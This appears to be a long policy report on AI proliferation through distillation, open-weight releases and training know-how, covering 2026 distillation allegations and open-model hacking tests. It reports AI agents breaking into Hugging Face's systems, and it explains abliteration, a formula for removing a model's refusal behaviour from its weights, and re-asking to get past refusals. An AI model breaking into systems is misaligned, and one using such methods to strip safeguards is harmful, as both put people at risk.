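Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning alone on every test, and the distilled 14-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained that way. The 7-billion-parameter student also beat the 32-billion-parameter model in maths but did worse on science questions, which depend more on knowledge that a small model has less room to store. DeepSeek built the two smallest students, including this one, from Qwen models that already specialised in maths, which partly explains its maths results.

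The advantage of distillation over reinforcement learning alone varies a lot between developers. Over four tests, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model averaged 71.55%, while its counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.45%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares this with results from the French company Mistral, whose distilled model averaged 60.71%, against 58.91% with reinforcement learning only. Mistral's gap may be smaller because it had a weaker teacher model or a better recipe for reinforcement learning.

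Both comparisons leave out the cost of training the teacher model. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which learned to reason at length. Alibaba had released that model before OpenAI launched o1, so its training text couldn't have contained a reasoning model's traces. A developer can therefore build a reasoning model without another company's traces, but getting a good small one that way takes more compute and time.

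### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted Claude's coding and tool use, while DeepSeek targeted its reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, as a reward model would, and answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

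Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still underway. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A frontier developer's head start over a distiller is therefore mainly the time between finishing a model and selling it, plus the distiller's training time.

Anthropic reported a larger campaign in a 10 June letter to two senators. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

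By then the US government had taken up the issue. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns. He said these entities could then release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A bill to impose sanctions for such campaigns was advancing in the House of Representatives the same week, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026) reports.

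The strongest official claim came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and say it made development significantly faster and cheaper.

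Release dates cast doubt on some of the agencies' claims. The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but all three came out after V3 and R1. They may mean later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names, though they don't say so. They also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Lambert thinks the data is unlikely to have had any effect on K3. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but outsiders can't check the claim.

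In November, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, in an article The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies because they can pay for one expensive answer and train on it repeatedly.

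These documents are firmer evidence than the allegations because the people who did the work described it themselves. But they mostly concern small or specialised models, and they don't show how much distillation went into the leading Chinese models. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but they don't call for distilling American models.

An earlier Reuters review of over 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small, specialised models that run locally, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. This bears more directly on proliferation, because the company that sold the answers can't withdraw a model that runs on its owner's machines.

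China's embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. China's tone was milder in private. When American officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, The Straits Times reports, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign as preparation for export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms.

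### How much distillation contributes

NSA, CISA and the FBI inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. They didn't estimate how good the companies' models would have been without distillation, and neither did Anthropic when it wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

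Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. On the same assumption, the Alibaba campaign produced 290 to 720 billion. These amounts are small compared with the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, but large for post-training. Olmo 3's developers, for example, fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, concludes that MiniMax and Moonshot could have meaningfully improved their models' post-training with this data.

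He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. They contain between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, and the top of that range equals the amount DeepSeek used to turn Qwen into a good reasoner. But those Qwen models had not yet learned to reason at length, while DeepSeek by then had its own reasoning model, so the same amount of text would have taught that model much less.

Epoch AI makes the most careful attempt to estimate the gains from distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, and matching their scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute on science questions and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such figures because each comes from a single test. Broader evidence points to smaller gains. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only part of its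 training. OpenAI's mini models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that a trailing developer would need several times as much compute without distillation, but less than ten times as much. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, so distillation would narrow that gap but not close it.

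Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's central guess for all training, a threefold saving in compute equals a little under six months of progress and a fivefold saving a little over eight. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, with a range of four to 14. By these figures, losing distillation could double the lag, but the real effect is probably smaller, because the tenfold rate is itself partly based on models that learned from other models' answers, and a company that lost access to one teacher model would find other data.

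Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that people have "oversold" the effect of distillation. He considers a stronger model's answers an excellent and efficient way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that cutting off distillation completely would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies most, because large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products.

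The effect should also shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning on borrowed answers will account for less of the final result. Reinforcement learning works on the student's own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. A follower can borrow tasks and grades from a teacher, but it still has to pay to generate the attempts, which uses most of the compute, and build the systems that run them. Lambert expects distillation to remain most useful when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics.

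He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Groups that publish their training data have struggled to improve their results by switching to the most capable models, and a smaller model has sometimes worked better. The teacher can also be an open model from outside the US. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for a model it released in July.

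Toner told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but that several other factors are "at least as important", including their own inventions and other ways of obtaining American secrets. She added that public information doesn't show how large a role it plays. An American official later told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

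Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, which it says distillation undermines. Osmonbekov (2026) connects Anthropic's dispute with Alibaba to doubts about how well Anthropic can defend its lead, ahead of a planned stock market listing. Lambert and Beren have both used distillation to build open models. Toner and Epoch AI, who have no model to sell, take a middle position that distillation does help followers but is not decisive.

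Distillation could have a larger effect if followers use the time they save to speed up later research. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that each generation of distilled models gives Chinese developers lasting gains just as AI begins to speed up AI research. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, saving several months could matter far more in 2027 than it did in 2024, but nobody knows how strong this feedback loop is.

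Distillation mostly helps a follower stay close behind the leader, since a student model rarely surpasses its teacher. Interconnects describes one exception, a period when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was ahead of Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. In the race model, a close rival pushes the leader to take risks, so distillation can intensify racing without changing who leads. Distillation also widens access, because a group that could never train a general frontier model can afford to train a narrow student.

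A distilled model's safeguards depend on what its developer does after distillation. Anthropic argues that distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that collects useful answers has no reason to collect refusals. But DeepSeek gave R1 its own safety training, and a developer that doesn't care about safety would release a model without safeguards whether or not it had used distillation.

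### What protection costs

When a company hides traces from competitors, it also hides them from customers and outside researchers. Customers can't see which step led to a wrong answer, and researchers can't tell whether a model solved a problem, remembered the answer or exploited a flaw in the test. Raw traces are an imperfect record of what a model computes, but they are one of the few records people can read. Some early academic research on reasoning models relied on Gemini's traces, which researchers could no longer use after Google decided to hide them.

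*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a compromise: the developer rewords each trace so that readers keep the information but student models learn less from it. This would suit most customers better than a short summary. It would help less with safety research, where the original wording can matter.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter" their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as large volumes of repetitive prompts on a few narrow subjects, but a researcher running a benchmark would send similar prompts. If a developer mistook this testing for distillation, the researcher would unknowingly get worse answers and report the model as less capable, or less dangerous, than it is. Toner expects many defences to flag legitimate users by mistake. Anthropic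 has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

Complete protection would require a developer to stop selling general access to its strongest model and keep it for its own staff or selected customers. Epoch AI lists this among the limits on how far distillation can take a follower. According to Interconnects, leading companies are unlikely to stop selling access to developers soon, because too much of their business depends on it. If one did, governments and the public would also take longer to learn what its best model could do.

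Toner warns against using intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks. Governments mostly need information that would be of little use to someone training a rival model, such as test results, the goals a developer trains its model to follow, and the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are enough. For more sensitive material, she suggests letting an independent auditor work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. Such an auditor could read raw traces without adding to anyone's training data, but the university groups that once studied Gemini's traces would still lack access.

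## Model weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights has the model itself. They need chips and some engineering skill to run it, but no research or training data. Distillation gives a follower only an approximation of another company's model, and the follower must first buy that model's answers and train on them.

### What a recipient gets

Moonshot AI released the weights of its largest model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Downloading it takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection.

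The recipient of K3's weights can immediately use all of the model's abilities and can fine-tune it for other purposes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists further advantages: users can keep their data on their own machines, pay only for compute, and rely on a model that no supplier can change or discontinue.

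They also escape the supplier's limits. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, filter requests with a separate program and ban customers, but none of this works on somebody else's computer. What remains is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and the recipient can remove that too. One method is abliteration. The user runs the model on requests it refuses and on harmless ones, averages the numbers inside the network for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* that roughly represents refusing. The user then changes each block of weights *W* that feeds into those numbers to

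*W′* = *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*

so that the block can no longer produce anything in that direction. This takes no further training.

Users can often get open models to help with hacking with little effort. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the Chinese company's open model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing software to exploit a security flaw. DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

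The recipient of a download learns less about how to build the next model. The files reveal much of the architecture, including the number of layers and experts, but they don't contain the training text, the training settings or the failed experiments. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialists in maths, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, then trained a single student model to match them all. Someone who downloads V4 gets the combined model, but to train a successor the same way they would also need the tasks and rewards used to train the specialists.

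The weights do help with distillation, because a student can learn from the full token probabilities, which a closed model's customers don't get.

### Running costs

In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier compared the cost of running a model with the cost of developing one. He estimated that running BLOOM, which is about the size of GPT-3, for 24 hours would cost $240 and produce 150 million English words. Writing the equivalent of 1% of all tweets for a year would cost $160,000 in compute and $250,000 in labour. He put the "largest viable deployment" of such a model at $2.6 million, or 20% (90% interval: 10% to 68%) of the compute cost of developing it.

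The 20% figure is probably out of date for the biggest companies, because Cottier wrote before ChatGPT and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. It matters less for proliferation, since a small group doesn't need the largest viable deployment.

V4 Pro shows how large the difference is today. DeepSeek pretrained the model, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, on 33 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 49×10⁹ × 33×10¹² = 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or roughly 10¹¹ FLOP, so pretraining took as much compute as generating 99 trillion tokens. The actor with 10²² FLOP in the earlier examples has about a thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain V4 Pro, but can use the model to generate 100 billion tokens.

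The gap is smaller in dollars, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it and the price of generated text presumably covers other costs. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed and costing $2 an hour each, the pretraining run would cost about $14 million. The same money buys 4 trillion output tokens at the $3.48 per million that DeepSeek charged in spring 2026. A single use is still cheap. AISI estimates that running V4 Pro for 100 million tokens on a simulated cyberattack costs $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices. The same run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

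Memory is a bigger obstacle to running K3 than computation. Its weights fill at least twenty 80-gigabyte chips, which cost about $350,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour each. A company or a criminal group could afford that, but most individuals couldn't. They can pay a hosting company for access to K3 instead, though the host can monitor and ban them.

### How far open models trail

Several groups have measured how long it takes for someone to release the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones.

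Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the best model in existence by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better, meaning that the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data.

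That test is lenient, and the gap grows to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher. Over the whole period, the best open model trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index (90% interval: 7 to 11). OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so four months looks like the low end of the plausible range.

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave every model and every task a score on the same scale. The probability that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

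*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

and CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. By this measure, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older.

AISI tested only hacking skills. It gave models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, and let them attack simulated company networks. The table compares these measurements with two others.

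| Measurement | Open model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best on each day | Many benchmarks | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would make the measured gap too small. It adds that developers of closed models don't always sell their best ones, which has the same effect.

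Measurements differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI's internal tests found a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. But Epoch AI's general figure rose from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026. A gap in months also doesn't show how much stronger the leading model is. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on another index, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

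### Developers' claims and outside tests

Developers tend to rate their own models closer to the frontier than outside evaluators do. DeepSeek says V4 Pro trails the best models by three to six months in reasoning, while CAISI puts the gap at eight months overall. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

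Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* makes the more modest claim that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beats every other model tested. The Decoder points out that all of these results are Moonshot's own. In several coding tests, the company ran K3 with its own software and took competitors' scores from elsewhere.

K3's results in outside tests varied widely by subject. It beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites, in tests by the evaluation company Arena. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also tested whether models could use 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run code of their choice. K3 succeeded with none of the flaws, while the leading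 models succeeded with 20 on average.

GLM-5.3 and K3 are nonetheless good enough to compete for paying customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a more recent release, describes a model that uses only 23 billion parameters per token. In its developer's own tests, the model ranks first or second among open models on most agent and coding benchmarks but is still well behind in expert-level science.

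Capabilities take longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. K3 itself would fill 49 top-end gaming cards of 32 gigabytes each, so an individual has to wait until someone trains and releases a smaller model with similar skills.

Smaller models are improving quickly. In September 2026, five months after V4 Pro, DeepSeek released a model with about a third as many parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model's pretrained version performs about as well as V4 Pro's in DeepSeek's internal tests. At half a byte per parameter, the new model would still need nine gaming cards.

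### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

The first widely used open language model of this kind spread through a leak. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then download the weights for free, including those of the largest version, which has 65 billion parameters and took about 5.5×10²³ FLOP to train on 1.4 trillion tokens.

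On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Three days later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for under $600. By the end of the month, a group led from Berkeley had trained Vicuna for about $300 on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. University researchers could get LLaMA from Meta legitimately, so the leak wasn't responsible for all of this work. It mainly let people without Meta's approval do such work too. Meta sent takedown requests for some copies, but others stayed online, and in July it released Llama 2 to almost everyone.

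Alibaba said in September 2025 that its Qwen models had passed 600 million downloads and had more than 170,000 derivative models. Download counts exaggerate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and many derivatives are minor variations that nobody uses. But even 1% of 170,000 would be 1,700 working variants that Alibaba doesn't control. Hosting companies also adopt new models quickly. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

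Moonshot could take K3 off its website, but it couldn't find or delete copies people have already downloaded. It doesn't know who has them, and a copy works without contacting Moonshot. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in the model next year, Moonshot can fix its own service and publish a safer version, but anyone who wants that ability will keep the old files. A licence doesn't help much either. K3's licence requires hosting businesses with over $20 million in annual revenue to reach an agreement with Moonshot, but a thief or an anonymous group would ignore it.

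A developer that is unsure about a model's risks has a reason to wait before releasing the weights, because it can't withdraw them if it finds a problem later. If it waits six months and finds nothing wrong, it can still release them, and users have lost six months of access. Released weights can also become more dangerous over time, since new post-training methods work on old models too.

Weights lose importance as they age, which limits the harm from any one release. Hardly anyone would choose the original LLaMA today, because much better models are free. Age does less to limit the harm from a specific dangerous skill. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear, unless defences have improved.

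Weights can also spread through theft. A thief gains everything a downloader does but would probably keep the copy secret, so theft may add one well-resourced actor, while a release adds thousands. That actor could be a state trying to catch up, and the victim might not know it had lost its lead. The size of the weights offers some protection. If a developer limited a server's outgoing traffic to a gigabyte an hour, copying a file as large as K3 would take 65 days. Leaks by trusted partners are harder to stop. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

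### Whether open weights intensify racing

Companies behind the frontier save the most when a model's weights are released. A company that starts from K3 doesn't have to pretrain its own model and can spend the money on post-training. A frontier developer has little use for weights weaker than its own, but it now faces more competitors, and some of them are closer to its level.

The perceived gap can also change within a day. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3's launch on 16 July undermined that view, a week before AISI and CAISI published much less alarming results. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington on the first day, before the weights were available.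 Much of the immediate racing effect therefore came from K3's capability results, though the promise to give away the weights made the challenge look more serious.

Open weights also threaten the income that pays for new models. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $200 million a month until a free equivalent appears, and nothing afterwards. The developer makes a profit of $600 million if the equivalent appears after eight months, but loses $200 million if it appears after four. A developer that expects four months may decide not to build the model, which would slow the race, or may try to release it sooner.

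Whether the leader earns more by releasing early depends on what determines when the free model arrives. If a competitor will release its weights in December regardless, each month of extra safety testing costs the leader $200 million in lost sales. If the competitor needs to train on answers from the leader's model, its own model will arrive about four months after the leader's, whenever that is, so an extra month of testing only postpones the leader's income. Distillation probably makes the second case more common. But followers also do much of their work independently, so a delay still loses the leader some sales.

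In practice, income hasn't collapsed. Anthropic reached its $65 billion while open models were only months behind, which suggests that many customers will pay a lot for the best model. Open models also aren't always cheaper. According to The Decoder, K3 costs about $0.94 per task, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol and about half as much as Opus 4.8. DeepSeek undercuts closed models by far more. AISI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost an average of $0.28 and Opus 4.5 an average of $12.50 on tasks that both always solved.

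Investors are still funding open developers. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value grew from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. But companies seem to want more control over what they give away. The licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 model only required very large users to display the model's name, while K3's licence restricts businesses that host the model. Epoch AI's data also list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through their owners' services, although both companies had built much of their reputation on open models.

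The evidence suggests that open weights intensify racing somewhat. They make followers stronger and shorten the period in which a leader can charge a premium. They could also reduce racing by depriving the leader of the money to continue, but this effect hasn't yet appeared in the revenue of the largest companies.

### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open release argue for judging a model's danger by its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it minus the harm they could already do with search engines, commercial models and public weights. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk if many websites explain it too.

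On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated network attack and K3 reached step 17. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models on public sale had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts, so K3 did nothing in this test that models already on the market couldn't do.

That comparison understates the risk K3 adds, because the testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. The public versions have these safeguards, and their owners can ban an attacker. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. GLM-5.2 is the fairer baseline for someone with bad intentions, and the marginal risk is the step from 11 to 17 and the occasional complete success. The simulated network also had no defenders and a planted route through it, so even a complete success is weak evidence that K3 could breach a well-protected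 company.

Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so judging releases one at a time misses their combined effect. If the next two open models reached steps 23 and 29, each would add only six steps to what was already public, and each developer could truthfully call its contribution small. Together, the two releases would take open models from about halfway through the attack to nearly the end.

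On the other hand, one developer's restraint may achieve little. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 21 August, less than four weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights, and Epoch AI ranks it as the top open model for hacking. If Moonshot had withheld K3's weights, attackers would probably have waited only those few weeks for an equally capable model. Several developers would have to withhold their weights together to delay attackers for longer.

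The marginal-risk argument is therefore strongest for a model that roughly matches existing open ones and weakest for the first open model with a new skill. In April, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The first open model to match them would add much more risk than K3 did. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models, before attackers have anything similar without safeguards.

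### The case for openness

Open weights are very useful to researchers. Interpretability work needs access to a network's internal numbers, and some of AISI's safety research depends on open models. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, which is impossible with a closed model once its developer has retired it. Critics can reply that many capable models are already public, so most of this work doesn't depend on each new release. This argument is weaker for research on behaviour that appears only in the strongest models, such as carrying out a long attack without help. A developer could give selected researchers access to those models' weights on its own machines, but it would then be choosing who studies its product.

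Supporters of openness point to Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this claim overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

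A later experiment supports his point about timing. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes for the Firefox browser before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim only had to click once. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws earlier, but users stay exposed until the update reaches them. Shortening that delay would help more here than giving both sides the same model.

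The remaining argument is that if only a few companies control the best models, they can decide who may use them, for what and at what price. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that a ban on Chinese open models would most hurt British firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

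That 80% also shows the weakness of the argument, because start-ups that depend on a few Chinese companies for their next model have mostly changed suppliers rather than become independent. They can keep the weights they have, but those weights will fall behind if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stop releasing new ones. Open weights also don't distribute power evenly. Everyone receives the same file, but a company with 20,000 suitable chips can run a thousand copies of K3, while a start-up with 20 chips can run one.

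## Training code, engineering details and know-how

A developer that builds a large model instead of downloading one has to turn published ideas into a training run that may last months on thousands of chips. Papers explain the ideas but usually leave out most of the engineering. Developers get the rest from shared software, one another's logs and settings, and people who have trained large models before.

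### Keeping thousands of chips working

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and the optimiser's two running averages. A model the size of GPT-3 therefore needs 2.8 terabytes, which fills 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed to process text.

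Developers usually divide the work in three ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes different text and averages its adjustments with the other groups. In tensor parallelism, several chips in one machine share the calculations within each layer. In pipeline parallelism, different machines hold different layers, and each machine passes its results to the next.

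If a developer splits the model into *p* stages, each on its own machine, and each batch of text into *m* pieces, the machines work like an assembly line. Each is idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time, while the line fills and empties. With 16 stages, that is 48% for 16 pieces and about 10% for 128, but chips process very small pieces inefficiently. The best compromise depends on the model, the chips and the network, so engineers often have to find it again on a new cluster.

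During long runs, the loss also sometimes jumps suddenly, and the model may not recover. Google saw about 20 such spikes while training the largest version of PaLM, but none in the smaller versions. Its engineers restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of text.

Moonshot AI later found a cause of loss spikes that it could remove. When it trained with the Muon optimiser, the attention scores computed from queries and keys sometimes grew far too large. Whenever a score *S* exceeded 100, Moonshot multiplied both the query weights and the key weights by √(100/*S*). For a score of 400, this halves both sets of weights and brings the score back to 100. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. A follower can add this rule in a few lines of code, but a follower that had trained only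 small models might not know the rule was needed.

Developers also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't learn, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Testing every combination of five values for each of four settings would take 625 runs, too many to do at full size. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI showed how to choose settings on a 40-million-parameter model and transfer them to one with 6.7 billion. The search still took 7% as much compute as training the larger model. A developer that publishes its final settings spares others much of that search, at least for similar models.

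Chips break down too, and one failure usually stops the whole run because the other chips need its results. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Developers limit the damage by regularly saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, but saving also takes time. If a save takes *δ* and failures are *M* apart on average, a standard approximation gives the best interval between saves as √(2*δM*). Saving and repeating lost work then take up about √(2*δ*/*M*) of the run. The table applies these formulas to clusters of different sizes, assuming chips fail as often as Meta's did.

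| Chips | Average time between failures | Time lost if a save takes 1 minute | Time lost if a save takes 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 264 days | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,024 | 2 days | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 26% | 7.4% |

At $2 per GPU-hour, saving checkpoints faster would have been worth about $3 million over Meta's 54 days. Someone with eight chips would gain very little. Publishing software that handles failures, like publishing Meta's communication software, therefore mainly helps other developers with very large clusters.

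### What developers release

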